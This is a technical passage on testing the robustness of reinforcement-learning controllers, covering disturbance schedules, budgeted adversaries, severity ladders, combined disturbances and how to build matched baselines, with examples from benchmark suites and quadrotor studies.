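Benchmark Simulation Model No. 1 (BSM1), a simulated wastewater treatment plant, supplies the disturbance itself as data, so every laboratory uses the same values and nobody needs to reproduce a random number generator. Its dry, rain and storm files each list the flow and composition of the incoming sewage every 15 minutes for 14 days. Testers score the controller on the second week, which includes a long wet spell in the rain file and two storms in the storm file. However, a controller may handle those two storms and fail in a third.

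The Real-World RL Suite, the collection of test environments from Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, returned to written rules. The user picks a physical quantity, such as the length of the pole on the cart, gives it a starting value, a minimum, a maximum and a typical step size, and chooses one of eight schedulers:

| Scheduler | What the quantity does at each update |
|---|---|
| Constant | Stays at the starting value |
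| Uniform | Takes a fresh random value between the limits |
| Random walk | Moves up or down by a random amount |
| Drift up, drift down | Moves randomly in one direction and stops at the limit |
| Cycle up, cycle down | Moves randomly in one direction and jumps back at the limit |
| Saw wave | Moves randomly to one limit, then back to the other |

The cyclic schedulers imitate equipment that wears out until someone repairs or replaces it. The suite changes the perturbed quantity only between episodes, so "drift" there means that each episode starts with a slightly different pole length, which stays fixed until the episode ends. The ramp in RobustRLlib instead weakens the motors during an episode, as the robot hops. The order of the episodes matters for controllers that keep learning, the kind Dulac-Arnold and colleagues had in mind. A controller with frozen weights and no memory between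 episodes faces one constant disturbance per episode, so for it drift differs from uniform sampling only in how often each value occurs.

### What steps, impulses, ramps and cycles reveal

A simple mechanical model shows why testers use several shapes. Take a mass $m$ on a track, with a controller that pushes it back towards the centre in proportion to its displacement $x$ and its speed. With an added force $f(t)$, the motion follows

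$$m\ddot x=-kx-c\dot x+f(t),$$

where $k$ and $c$ set how strongly the controller reacts to displacement and speed.

| Added force | Response of the mass | What the tester learns |
|---|---|---|
| Step: a constant $d$ from some moment on | Settles at $x=d/k$ | The lasting error that the controller never removes |
| Impulse: $d$ for a short time $w$ | Speed jumps by about $dw/m$, then the motion dies away | Whether the controller recovers, and how quickly |
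| Ramp: $rt$, growing steadily | Displacement approaches $\frac{r}{k}\left(t-\frac{c}{k}\right)$ and keeps growing | How much disturbance it takes to cause a failure |
| Cycle: $d\sin\omega t$ | Swings with amplitude $d/\sqrt{(k-m\omega^2)^2+c^2\omega^2}$ | Which rhythms the loop amplifies |

With $m=k=1$ and $c=0.2$, a constant force of size $d$ moves the mass by $d$. A cyclic force with the same peak moves it by $5d$ at the loop's natural frequency, but by only $d/15$ at four times that frequency. A test with one period, such as gear_sine_p500, can therefore miss a serious weakness at another period. The lasting error after a step is also informative, because engineers usually remove it with a term that accumulates past errors, and a network that reads only the present state has no memory of them.

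Learned controllers are nonlinear and the systems they control can fall over, so the formulas are only a guide to what to look for. Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022), in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, tested four cart-and-pole controllers with white noise, steps, impulses, sawtooth waves and triangle waves. They expected an impulse to be easier to handle than a step, since the disturbance is gone after two time steps. But when applied as a force on the pole or an error in the command, an impulse reduced performance as sharply as a step did, because the short shock was enough to start a fall. An impulse in the observations had little effect on any controller, even when it was very large, but sawtooth and triangle waves there quickly brought the score to zero.

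The shape of the perturbation also changed how the controllers ranked. RAP, which had trained against a population of adversaries, was the best of the four under white noise on the commands but the weakest under impulses. Plain PPO kept a nearly perfect score under steady command errors of up to 5 newtons. SAC, another standard training method, was slightly better than PPO under small steps but failed much sooner as the steps grew.

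Glossop and colleagues started every run from the same state and applied every step and impulse two time steps into the run. The results therefore apply to a system that has only just started moving. A shock after the pole has settled, or while the cart is moving fast, could give a different order. Repeating the test with several starting times would show whether it does, with little extra work.

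### Peak, dose and timing

Three of Hopper's gear configurations have the same largest deviation from normal, 0.2, and still put quite different demands on the controller. Write $g_t$ for the gear at step $t$, with 1 as normal. The mean absolute deviation over $T$ steps is

$$D=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}|g_t-1|.$$

If the gear is held at 0.8, every term is 0.2, so $D$ is 0.2. If it moves in a straight line from 1.0 to 0.8, the deviation grows from 0 to 0.2 and $D$ is 0.10. If it follows a sine wave between 0.8 and 1.2, $D$ is 0.2 times $2/\pi$, or about 0.13. The total dose is $D$ times the number of steps, so over 1,000 steps the three schedules give doses of 200, 100 and about 127.

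| Configuration | Largest deviation | Mean, whole episode | Mean, first 250 steps | Total movement of the gear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gear_static_0.8 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| gear_ramp_0.8 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.2 |
| gear_sine_p500 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 1.6 |

If a tester reports only "gear perturbation of 0.2", the dose is uncertain by a factor of two. Reporting the dose is not enough either, because half of the sine wave's dose comes from making the motors too strong, which may be easier or harder for a controller to handle than making them too weak.

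Timing matters most when the controller can fail early. Suppose Hopper falls at step 250 of the ramp. The gear has then reached only 0.95, and the average deviation so far is an eighth of what the constant configuration would have applied. Recording this as a failure "at 0.8" would greatly overstate the perturbation. The sine wave's starting phase matters for the same reason. The motors are stronger than normal for the first two seconds if the wave rises first, and weaker if it falls first. The published description of gear_sine_p500 gives the range and the period but no starting phase, so anyone repeating the test has to find that in the code.

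The last column of the table matters for controllers that adapt as they run. *Tracking Drift* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies controllers that keep learning under abrupt, linear, periodic and mixed drift. It bounds their loss relative to always using the best current policy, and the bound grows with the total distance the best policy moves. The movement of the gear roughly approximates that distance. By this measure, the sine wave is by far the hardest of the three schedules and the constant schedule is the easiest, the reverse of their order by dose.

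A schedule therefore has to specify its peak, total dose and timing. The seven entries are enough to calculate all three if the optional schedule gives the starting phase. A report should also give the dose each controller received before its episode ended.

### Attackers that choose their moment

A fixed schedule tests only the moments that its writer thought of. A tester can instead give an attacker a total budget for the episode and let it decide when to spend it. The attacks on observations in the previous section had a limit $\epsilon$ at every step, so they could strike at full strength throughout. An attacker with a total budget $B$ has to satisfy

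$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}|\delta_t|\le B,$$

where $\delta_t$ is the perturbation at step $t$, and a large attack now leaves less for later.

In *Two Can Play That Game*, Shah, Sinha and colleagues (2018) tested a learned controller for a computer security centre where analysts inspect about 1,920 alerts an hour. Each hour, the controller sets how many extra inspections to order from a reserve of 28,800 for two weeks. It has to keep the average wait for an inspection below four hours. Shah and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that adds false alerts to the normal flow. They trained it against the frozen controller, and it could observe the backlog and the controller's remaining reserve.

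The attacker could send 28,800 extra alerts over the two weeks. With a daily cap of about 2,057, it sent each day's alerts at the start of the day, and the wait never exceeded two hours in 500 simulated runs. Without the cap, it sent all the extra alerts in the first few hours, and the wait rose above two hours but never above three. With 10% more alerts and a daily cap again, it exhausted the controller's reserve towards the end of the two weeks, and the wait exceeded four hours in 22% of all hours.

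The result depends so strongly on the budget that calling a controller "robust to a timed attack" means little without stating it. Shah and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed inspection rate, an attacker whose alerts outnumber the controller's inspections by just over 4,800 can push the wait close to four hours whatever the controller does. Beyond that point, a test no longer distinguishes good controllers from bad ones.

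One of their attacks succeeded because of a detail that a short specification would probably omit. The controller could order inspections only in batches of 60, and in the original model, alerts also came in batches of 60. An attacker using batches of 30 triggered more extra inspection than its alerts required, which emptied the reserve and pushed the wait above four hours in 12% of hours. After retraining against this attack, the controller kept the wait under two hours 95% of the time. A specification should therefore include the smallest change an attacker can make as well as the largest.

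A total number of alerts has an obvious meaning, but a total amount of "disturbance" often does not. Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues (2021), in *ACREL*, define a budget that does have one. Their adversary works in a simulator where chance helps to decide the next state. At each step it multiplies the probability of every possible next state by a factor $\delta_t$, keeping the probabilities valid, and the product of the factors along the path must stay within the budget $\eta$:

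$$\delta_1(s_2)\,\delta_2(s_3)\cdots\delta_{T-1}(s_T)\le\eta.$$

With $\eta=20$, the adversary could raise the chance of one gust of wind from 5% to 100%. It could instead double the chance of a gust at each of four steps, which uses a factor of 16. If it makes an event less likely and the event happens anyway, its remaining budget grows.

The best such adversary lowers a controller's expected return to its conditional value at risk, the average return over the worst $1/\eta$ of ordinary episodes, so a budget of $\eta = 20$ corresponds to the worst 5%. Godbout and colleagues use this adversary to train cautious controllers, but the equation holds for any fixed controller, so a tester could use the adversary too. The budget would mean the same thing for every controller, and the adversary could cause only failures that can also happen without it. However, the tester must be able to read and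 change the simulator's probabilities, and many physics simulators have no randomness after the reset.

Some attacks choose which readings to perturb rather than when to perturb them. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a four-wheeled robot that has to reach a goal without touching hazards. An attack spread evenly over all the robot's readings caused small detours. An attack with the same budget, concentrated on the readings from the front, drove the robot into hazards and kept it from the goal. The paper's method, STAR, learns which readings matter in the present state and gives those most of the perturbation. Its limit applies at each step separately, so perturbing one step leaves no less of the budget for later steps. An earlier attack by Yen-Chen Lin and colleagues (2017) does choose when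 to act, and perturbs only the decisions that matter most.

An attacker that reacts to the state has no timetable to publish in advance, so the tester has to record the perturbation applied at every step as well as fill in the attacker's specification card. Others can then replay a failure on the same controller. The recording is a poor test of a different controller, which may be vulnerable at other times.

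### Severity ladders

Testing at a single strength reveals little about where a controller starts to fail, so testers usually run a series of increasing strengths. RobustRLlib has four levels, Q1 to Q4. For Hopper, gravity is set to 0.9 and 1.1 times normal at Q1, 0.8 and 1.2 at Q2, 0.7 and 1.3 at Q3, and 0.6 and 1.4 at Q4. Every level includes both lower and higher gravity, which helps because a controller may cope with low gravity but fail under high gravity.

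Elsewhere in the library, the levels are harder to interpret. For a robot arm that reaches towards a target, the gear settings from Q1 to Q4 are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 2. They run from mildest to most severe if severity is the difference from the normal value of 1, because 2 is farther from 1 than 0.1 is. By ratio, however, doubling the gear is the mildest of the four changes and dividing it by ten is the most severe. The averages for Q4 therefore mix settings whose severity depends on the scale used. Ratios usually work better for quantities that multiply, such as mass, friction and gear.

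The Real-World RL Suite has a similar problem, because its levels widen but don't consistently move away from normal. The four levels for the length of the cart's pole widen around the normal value of 1, from 0.9–1.1 to 0.3–3.0. But for the humanoid's joint damping, the published table gives a normal value of 0.1 and an easiest range of 0.6–0.8. If the table is correct, the easiest level excludes the normal robot, while the hardest, 0.1–1.2, includes it.

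A ladder of perturbation levels is easier to interpret when one level matches measurements from a real machine. For the vision-language-action model that fits a battery into a computer mouse, Chen and colleagues set Q2 to the delay of 83 milliseconds and the command noise of 0.020 radians recorded in the physical robot's logs. Q1 is therefore milder than real operation, and Q3 and Q4 are harsher. A failure at Q2 means that the controller would probably fail in ordinary use, whereas without the measurements it would show only that the controller failed before Q3.

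### Combined disturbances

Most ladders change one factor at a time, which makes the results easy to interpret. The objection is that real machines have worn motors, late signals and noisy sensors all at once, and the effects don't simply add up. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested this by combining mild settings, each of which alone let the controllers score close to their best. The easy combination included three-step delays for both readings and commands, a little noise, and occasional stuck or missing sensor values. The table shows average scores out of 1,000 for a training method, D4PG.

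| Task | No disturbance | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 860 | 482 | 175 | 108 |
| Two-legged walker | 983 | 514 | 75 | 60 |
| Four-legged robot | 999 | 788 | 268 | 281 |
| Humanoid | 934 | 103 | 1 | 1 |

These controllers also trained under the combined disturbances, including delayed rewards, so some of the loss comes from learning being harder. The table shows that good scores on separate tests give little assurance about performance under the combination, though we can't tell from it how a controller trained in normal conditions would have done.

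RobustRLlib also includes combined schedules, with ranges adapted from earlier robotics projects. In the Hopper schedule, the program draws new multipliers for friction, mass and gear at the start of each episode, using a logarithmic scale so that halving a quantity is as likely as doubling it. It also adds noise to the commands, delays them by one or two steps, and pushes the torso with 119 newtons every five seconds. Chen and colleagues tested two controllers this way, and both fell below half of their normal scores.

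Moderate changes in gear and mass can combine into a larger one. Gear can fall to 0.84 and mass can rise to 1.17 times their nominal values, which leaves the robot with 28% less force per kilogram, although neither factor has moved by more than 17%. With random draws, the chance that both values fall in the worst tenth of their ranges is 1% per episode, so a test of 20 episodes has only an 18% chance of including such an episode.

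Testing every combination is rarely possible. Eight factors with four abnormal settings each need 32 single-factor tests. Testing all pairs adds another 448, and testing every combination, including the normal settings, takes 390,625. A reasonable compromise is to run the single-factor tests first, then test the pairs that engineers expect to interact, such as delay with weak motors, and finally search the full combined range for the worst case.

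When a combination of perturbations causes a failure, the tester can remove one at a time to find out which ones the failure depends on. This works only if every perturbation has its own random seed, as in RobustRLlib. With a single shared stream of random numbers, switching off the sensor noise would also change the direction of the next push.

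## What is a matched reward-trained baseline?

Suppose a developer trains a walking robot's controller against an adversary, and the new controller survives attacks that make a standard one fall. The adversary may be the reason, but if the new controller also trained for longer, had a larger network or received more sensor readings, any of those could be the reason instead. A matched baseline is a reward-trained controller that shares everything with the candidate except the mechanism under test, so the difference between their scores measures the mechanism's effect. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a baseline as an experimental control and warns that a mediocre method can look strong against a weak baseline, and that an unfair baseline can make a good method look weak.

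The choice of baseline can change a method's measured benefit several-fold. In RobustRLlib, Chen and colleagues tested three methods that learn from recorded data using a generative model of the robot's dynamics. On a scale where 0 is usually a random controller's score and 100 an expert's, the three beat the average of six standard methods by 9.8 points. All three build on one of those standard methods, IQL, and they beat it by only 2.5 points, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 4.9. About three-quarters of the apparent benefit came from IQL being better than the average standard method.

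Some studies have no baseline. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey that includes the control of particle accelerators, lists 13 works with results but no comparison, and another 11 that compare only with human operators, random sampling or other learned controllers.

### What has to match

| Quantity | What the two controllers should share | Effect of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
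| Task objective | Reward, tasks and starting conditions in training or tuning | A controller tuned for another goal looks weak at this one |
| Observations | Sensor readings, and any memory of past readings | Better information looks like robustness |
| Look-ahead | Knowledge of upcoming targets | The controller without it reacts late |
| Actuator limits | Type of command, maximum force, motor delay | A controller trained without the limits gives commands that the machine can't carry out |
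| Network size | The range of sizes open to each method | One size may suit one method and ruin another |
| Training steps | Simulator steps, including those an adversary uses | Longer training looks like a better method |
| Tuning trials | Number of settings tried, and the score that picks the winner | The more heavily tuned controller wins |
| Exposure to disturbances | Kinds and ranges of disturbance during training | Familiarity with the test looks like a special ability |
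| Nominal performance | Similar scores with nothing perturbed | A controller that achieves little has little to lose |

The tester sets the first eight directly, but nominal performance results from training, so it needs different treatment. The attacks on the two controllers also have to match, a separate condition called equal pressure.

### Learned and geometric control of drones

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study of such mismatches, examined how earlier papers had compared reinforcement learning with geometric control on quadrotors, which are drones with four rotors. Engineers derive geometric controllers from the equations of motion. Many researchers had come to believe that reinforcement learning follows a flight path more accurately.

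A geometric controller has two nested loops. The outer loop computes the acceleration that would bring the drone back to its path, and the inner loop tilts the drone so that its rotors push that way. Apart from a term that offsets gravity, the outer loop asks for

$$\ddot p_{\text{des}}=-K_p(p-p_d)-K_v(v-v_d)+\ddot p_d,$$

where $p$ and $v$ are position and velocity, the subscript $d$ marks their desired values, and $K_p$ and $K_v$ are gains that someone has to tune.

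Kunapuli and colleagues identified three asymmetries:

- **Objective.** Training optimises a learned controller for an explicit reward, whereas engineers usually adjust gains by hand until the result seems good enough.
- **Data.** A learned controller can train on the paths it will fly. Engineers often tune near hover, partly because a crash would damage the drone, and then keep the same gains for fast flight.
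- **Look-ahead.** Some learned controllers receive the next points on the path. The geometric controller uses the same information through its last term, $\ddot p_d$, but comparisons often dropped that term or replaced it with one that accumulates past errors.

Without the $\ddot p_d$ term, the drone settles at a distance $a/K_p$ from its target if the path accelerates steadily at $a$ and the drone delivers whatever acceleration the outer loop requests.

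Four earlier papers in their survey compared the two kinds of controller. All four optimised the learned controller for its objective, but none optimised the geometric controller for that objective or tuned it on moving paths. One of the four gave its learned controller full look-ahead and its geometric controller incomplete look-ahead. In the other three, neither controller had look-ahead, and the learned controllers had trained on tasks like hovering, so the bias didn't always have the same source.

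To remove the asymmetries, Kunapuli and colleagues used the same reward for both controllers. They trained the learned controller with PPO for 200 million simulator steps and used Optuna, an automatic tuning program, to set the geometric controller's eight gains. They trained and tuned the controllers on the same family of looping paths, from the same range of starting states, and gave both the next 10 waypoints. The table shows average results over 1,000 simulated flights by a quadrotor with a rigid arm. The error is the distance between the arm's tip and its path, and the maximum reward is 15.

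| Controller | Departure from the matched version | Position error (m) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | None | 0.117 | 13.62 |
| Learned | Trained on hovering | 0.172 | 13.49 |
| Learned | No look-ahead | 0.406 | 11.56 |
| Geometric | None | 0.136 | 13.79 |
| Geometric | Tuned on hovering | 0.153 | 13.70 |
| Geometric | Tuned by hand | 0.167 | 13.49 |
| Geometric | No look-ahead | 0.318 | 11.94 |
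| Geometric | Accumulated error instead of look-ahead | 0.350 | 11.52 |

The learned controller's error is a third of that of the geometric controller in the last row, but only 14% smaller than that of the fully matched geometric controller, which earns slightly more reward than the learned one. Look-ahead accounts for most of the difference between these two comparisons, since hand tuning and tuning on hovering each add about 0.03 metres or less to the error. When neither controller has look-ahead, the geometric one is more accurate, so giving look-ahead to only one controller can be enough to decide which ranks higher.

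Kunapuli and colleagues conclude that geometric control does better on the reward, but their results support this only for the drone with the arm. On a plain quadrotor, the learned controller had a higher reward (14.20 against 13.45) and a lower position error (0.119 against 0.158 metres). With the mismatches removed, the remaining differences reflect the controllers themselves more closely. The learned controller corrects a large initial error faster but keeps a small offset from the path, while the geometric controller eventually reaches the path exactly.

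When the drone had 1.53 seconds to reach the ball, the learned controller caught every ball and the geometric controller caught 49%. With 1.99 seconds, the learned controller caught 99% and the geometric controller caught 97%. However, the learned controller observed the arm's tip, while the geometric controller observed the drone's centre of mass. Kunapuli and colleagues therefore trained another learned controller that observed only the centre of mass, and it caught 85% with 1.53 seconds. Better observations explain some of the learned controller's advantage, but most of it remains when the observations match.

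All of this took place in simulation, and Kunapuli and colleagues did not rerun the earlier studies. Their results show how much each mismatch can matter, but not how much it inflated any particular published result.

### Motors and commands

The same study includes an example of mismatched actuator limits. Kunapuli and colleagues tested controllers in a simulator whose motors respond with a delay and have a maximum output. A learned controller trained without these limits earned a reward of 2.9, and one trained with them earned 13.1. The geometric controller earned 12.7 or 12.6, depending on whether its tuning had included the limits. If a developer claimed that the geometric controller was robust to realistic motors, its reward would be more than four times the baseline's if the baseline were the first learned controller, but slightly lower than the baseline's if it were the second.

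The baseline must also use the same type of command as the candidate. *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza, 2022) compared trained drone controllers that differed only in what they commanded: a velocity, a total thrust with turning rates, or the thrust of each rotor. Controllers that commanded total thrust and turning rates coped better with changed dynamics than those that commanded each rotor, because a conventional inner controller used motion-sensor readings to hold the requested rates. If one of these two types had been the candidate and the other the baseline, the inner controller's contribution would have looked like robust learning.

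In their set-up, the critic received the simulated drone's true mass and drag during training, which the controller never observed. It is easy to overlook that a matched baseline needs the same information in training, even though that information is unavailable during the test.

### Code, network size and training steps

Two programs that implement the same algorithm can produce very different controllers. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran three published implementations of TRPO, the predecessor of PPO, with the same network size. The implementations scored 2,674, 1,303 and 2,828 on Hopper, and 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah.

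Differences in starting code still affect results in *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses language models to rewrite reinforcement learning algorithms. Two sets of starting programs differed by an average of 23% in return over nine tasks, and by 11,002 to 5,094 on HalfCheetah. After the automated search had put equal effort into both, they still differed by 13%. The safest baseline therefore uses the candidate's own code with the mechanism being tested switched off.

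Using the same network size for both methods can still be unfair. Henderson and colleagues found that PPO scored 2,790 on Hopper with two hidden layers of 64 units, but 61 when the policy network had layers of 400 and 300. One implementation of another method, DDPG, did better on HalfCheetah with the larger network. The larger network made each of PPO's updates about 33 times bigger by a standard measure, so PPO would have needed different settings. A tester who copied the candidate's network into the baseline and changed nothing else could ruin the baseline while appearing to match it. Letting each method choose from the same range of sizes avoids this.

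Training length is easier to match in principle, but it is often unequal in published comparisons. In their main benchmark, Chen and colleagues trained plain PPO for 2 million steps and ATLA, which trains a controller against an SA-RL adversary, for about 5 million. They kept both budgets from the 2021 paper that introduced ATLA, so their comparison has the same bias towards ATLA. Training plain PPO for 5 million steps would show how much of ATLA's advantage comes from the extra training.

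In adversarial training, the adversary's practice also uses simulator steps, so the comparison depends on whether those steps are counted. For a claim about what adversarial training does, it makes sense to give the two controllers equal steps, although the candidate then uses more simulation in total. Equal totals suit a claim about the best use of a fixed amount of simulation, but they leave the candidate's controller with less practice than the baseline.

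### Tuning effort

Unequal tuning can make identical methods score differently. Suppose scores across settings are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of 10 trials will on average be $1.5\sigma$ above the mean, and the best of 100 trials $2.5\sigma$ above it. A developer who tries 100 settings for the candidate and 10 for the baseline should expect the candidate to lead by about one $\sigma$ even if its mechanism does nothing.

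Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran 82,620 experiments on teams of learned controllers for robot hands, drone swarms, traffic signals and power grids. Better settings alone improved performance under disturbance by an average of 35%, and in 9 of 18 tasks the settings mattered more than the choice of algorithm. The same settings improved methods designed for robustness by 66%, so a comparison could be biased toward either the robust method or the baseline, depending on which was tuned. These percentages come from teams and may not carry over to single controllers.

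Li and colleagues also found that tuning for normal conditions helps under mild disturbances but is less reliable under strong ones. Some common practices, such as sharing one network among all members of a team, could make the controllers less robust. The candidate and the baseline therefore need to match in how their settings are chosen, as well as in the number of trials. If the developer picked the candidate's settings by its score under disturbance, the developer needs to pick the baseline's settings the same way.

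*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends stating the tuning budget, such as 30 validation runs for every algorithm, followed by tests with fixed settings on new random seeds. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the single budget with a curve. It defines a method as an algorithm together with a fixed range for each setting. The tester trains many controllers with settings drawn from those ranges and records their scores. A program then simulates tuning many times, choosing which controller to try next and recording how good the best choice is after each number of test episodes.

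*Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applied this to a maze task with 60 combinations of settings. The method's success rate reached 80% after 35 evaluations and 84% after 200. Plotting such a curve for both the candidate and the baseline would show whether the candidate leads at every budget or only after heavy tuning.

The curves still depend on the ranges. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) describes an easy check, which compares how often a setting falls within 5% of the edge of its range in the best 10% of trials and in all trials. If the best trials cluster near the edge, better settings probably lie outside the range, and the baseline has not been tuned fairly.

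### Three baselines for three questions

"The baseline" in a robustness paper can mean any of three controllers.

| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Plain reward training | Does the candidate beat ordinary practice? |
| Reward training with the same disturbances | Does the mechanism add anything to having met such disturbances before? |
| The candidate with its mechanism removed | Does this part of the candidate produce the gain? |

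The second is usually domain randomisation. At the start of each training episode, the simulator draws physical quantities such as mass or friction from fixed ranges, and the controller learns to cope with the whole range. Kaufmann and colleagues, for example, varied their drone's mass and inertia by 30% in either direction.

Exposure to varied dynamics during training can produce a gain that looks like the effect of a better mechanism. Chen and colleagues trained SAC with randomisation, varying gravity, body proportions and motor strength on the walking and hopping tasks between 0.9 and 1.1 times normal. Q1, the mildest level of their test, uses exactly those limits, and plain SAC never trained on them. A candidate that beats only plain SAC at Q1 might therefore owe its whole advantage to similar training. Randomised SAC is also a strong baseline, because it did best of the methods that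 train by interacting with a simulator in their tests of changed dynamics and delayed commands.

More randomisation doesn't always help. When Kunapuli and colleagues varied a quadrotor's mass, inertia and thrust, 20% randomisation in training raised the learned controller's reward from 13.35 to 13.56. The geometric controller's reward rose from 12.01 to 12.16 with 20% randomisation in its tuning, but fell to 11.83 with 40%, so the range of randomisation needs to be tuned for each controller.

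For a candidate that trains against an adversary, the closest equivalent to a matched baseline is a controller trained with random disturbance of the same size, which works rather like a placebo in a drug trial. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) compares robot controllers that had further training with no disturbance, random disturbance or adversarial disturbance. Each did best when tested under the condition it was trained in. If an adversarially trained controller wins only under adversarial disturbance, that is therefore weak evidence of general robustness.

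The third baseline needs the most care, because a candidate often has several new parts. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) is an example to follow. PPO and TRPO limit each update to the controller in different ways, and PPO's reputed advantage was credited to this difference. The standard PPO program also contained extras that the TRPO program lacked, such as rescaled rewards and a falling learning rate. Engstrom and colleagues therefore trained controllers using both methods, with and without the extras, and used at least 80 controllers for each result.

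| Task | TRPO, no extras | PPO, no extras | TRPO with extras | PPO with extras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,142 | 2,466 | 2,513 |
| Walker2d | 2,791 | 2,735 | 3,050 | 3,292 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 674 | 1,030 | 806 |

The usual comparison is between the last column and the first, and it puts PPO 470 points ahead on Hopper. When both sides have the extras, PPO leads by 47. On Humanoid, the same change turns PPO's 220-point lead into a 224-point deficit. One comparison may not be enough, because PPO's update rule raises the Humanoid score without the extras but lowers it when they are included.

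Engstrom and colleagues then removed the limit on updates that defines PPO and searched for new settings for the remaining algorithm. Without the limit, the controllers scored 2,371 on Hopper, 2,867 on Walker2d and 831 on Humanoid. The limit therefore helps on the first two tasks and makes no clear difference on the third. The new search was essential because settings chosen for a complete system may not suit the system with a part missing. They measured ordinary reward, but the design works equally well for scores under attack.

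RobustRLlib's version of ATLA-SA is a good candidate for a matched baseline because it combines a learned adversary, SA-PPO's penalty and a memory of the last 100 steps, none of which plain PPO has. The memory may have a large effect. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports that PPO controllers with a robustness penalty looked more robust in its tests than in the papers that introduced them, probably because the versions it tested had a memory. The natural baseline for ATLA-SA is PPO with the same memory and the same 5 million steps, but no adversary or penalty.

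### Matching nominal performance

A controller that barely moves is hard to disturb. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) gives scores for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, without an attack and under the worst of six attacks:

| Controller | No attack | Worst attack | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 4,622 | 336 | 7% |
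| RADIAL-PPO | 2,531 | 426 | 17% |
| CAR-PPO | 4,755 | 4,303 | 90% |

RADIAL-PPO and CAR-PPO both add a robustness mechanism to PPO. Under attack, RADIAL-PPO keeps more than twice as large a share of its normal score as plain PPO does. However, it scores just 90 points more than plain PPO under attack and 2,091 points less in normal operation. CAR-PPO matches plain PPO in normal operation and scores much higher under attack, so a lower starting score can't explain its advantage.

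When nominal scores differ, it is better to adjust the candidate than to stop the baseline's training early. Stopping early would create a new mismatch in training steps, and early stopping was one of the settings that improved robustness in the experiments of Li and colleagues. Most robustness mechanisms have an adjustable strength, such as the weight of a penalty, so the developer can train several versions of the candidate at different strengths and compare the baseline with the one whose nominal score is closest. If none comes close, the report should give both scores for both controllers and leave out the percentage.

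### Candidates that don't train

Some candidates, such as model predictive control, are not trained. Model predictive control uses a model of the machine to predict the effects of possible commands over the next few moments, then carries out the best one. It has no training steps or network size to match, but researchers can still match the objective, observations, look-ahead, actuator limits and tuning. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) uses Optuna to tune both the model predictive controller and the learned controllers it is compared with, so that poor settings don't decide the result.

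*When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) calls the tuning of a classical controller a "hidden confound". Poor tuning leaves the learned controller too much room to improve, while tuning the classical controller on reward information it should not have biases the result the other way. The paper uses classical controllers as teachers for learned ones, so access to the reward can count as a leak. In a direct contest, it is fairer to tune both controllers on the same reward, as Kunapuli and colleagues did.

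The model of the machine needs to be matched too. A predictive controller contains equations of motion, and a learned baseline gets similar information from training in a simulator. The two start with equal information if the simulator uses the same equations and the test changes the machine in ways that neither developer knew about.

### Unequal compute

Giving both controllers equal compute is sometimes impractical. According to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a controller with a few well-chosen parameters may need only tens of experiments where reinforcement learning needs millions. A shared limit of 50 experiments would leave the learned baseline useless, while a limit of 200 million would barely improve the other controller.

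Which of two learned controllers trained more can depend on whether training is measured in steps or hours. Chen and colleagues trained PPO for 2 million steps in 0.8 hours and SAC for 1 million steps in 1.6 hours on the same type of processor, so PPO took twice as many steps in half the time. Steps are the better unit when experience is hard to collect, as on a physical robot, and hours are better when experience is easy to simulate. The count should include tuning, as it does for the learned controllers in *To Learn or Not to Learn*.

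One practical solution is to train the baseline until more training stops helping. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning* set its budgets this way, using trial runs to find the smallest budget at which rewards level off. Once the baseline levels off, the candidate's lead is unlikely to come from its extra compute. The tester should also check that the baseline has levelled off under disturbance, because robustness may still be rising or falling after the nominal score has settled.

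### A reward that omits safety

Reward training does not discourage harm that the reward leaves out. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, a robot arm had to open a drawer without straining its joints beyond a set limit. PPO with domain randomisation opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes, as reliably as SPiDR-PPO, a method designed for safety under changed dynamics. But SPiDR-PPO stayed within the strain limit in 84% of episodes, while randomised PPO never did.

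The result is a fair warning about reward as a measure of safety. As evidence for SPiDR's mechanism it is much weaker, because only one of the two controllers had received any training signal about joint strain. SPiDR differs from randomised PPO in two ways. It has a limit on strain, and it adds an extra penalty where its predictions of the next state disagree. To test the penalty by itself, a tester would train a baseline on

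$$r_t-\lambda c_t,$$

where $c_t$ is the strain at step $t$ and $\lambda$ is a weight, raised until the average strain meets the limit. This is still ordinary reward training, with a reward that includes the property under test. The original baseline is worth keeping beside it, because it shows what happens when a developer forgets to include safety in the reward.

### Equal resources or best recipes?

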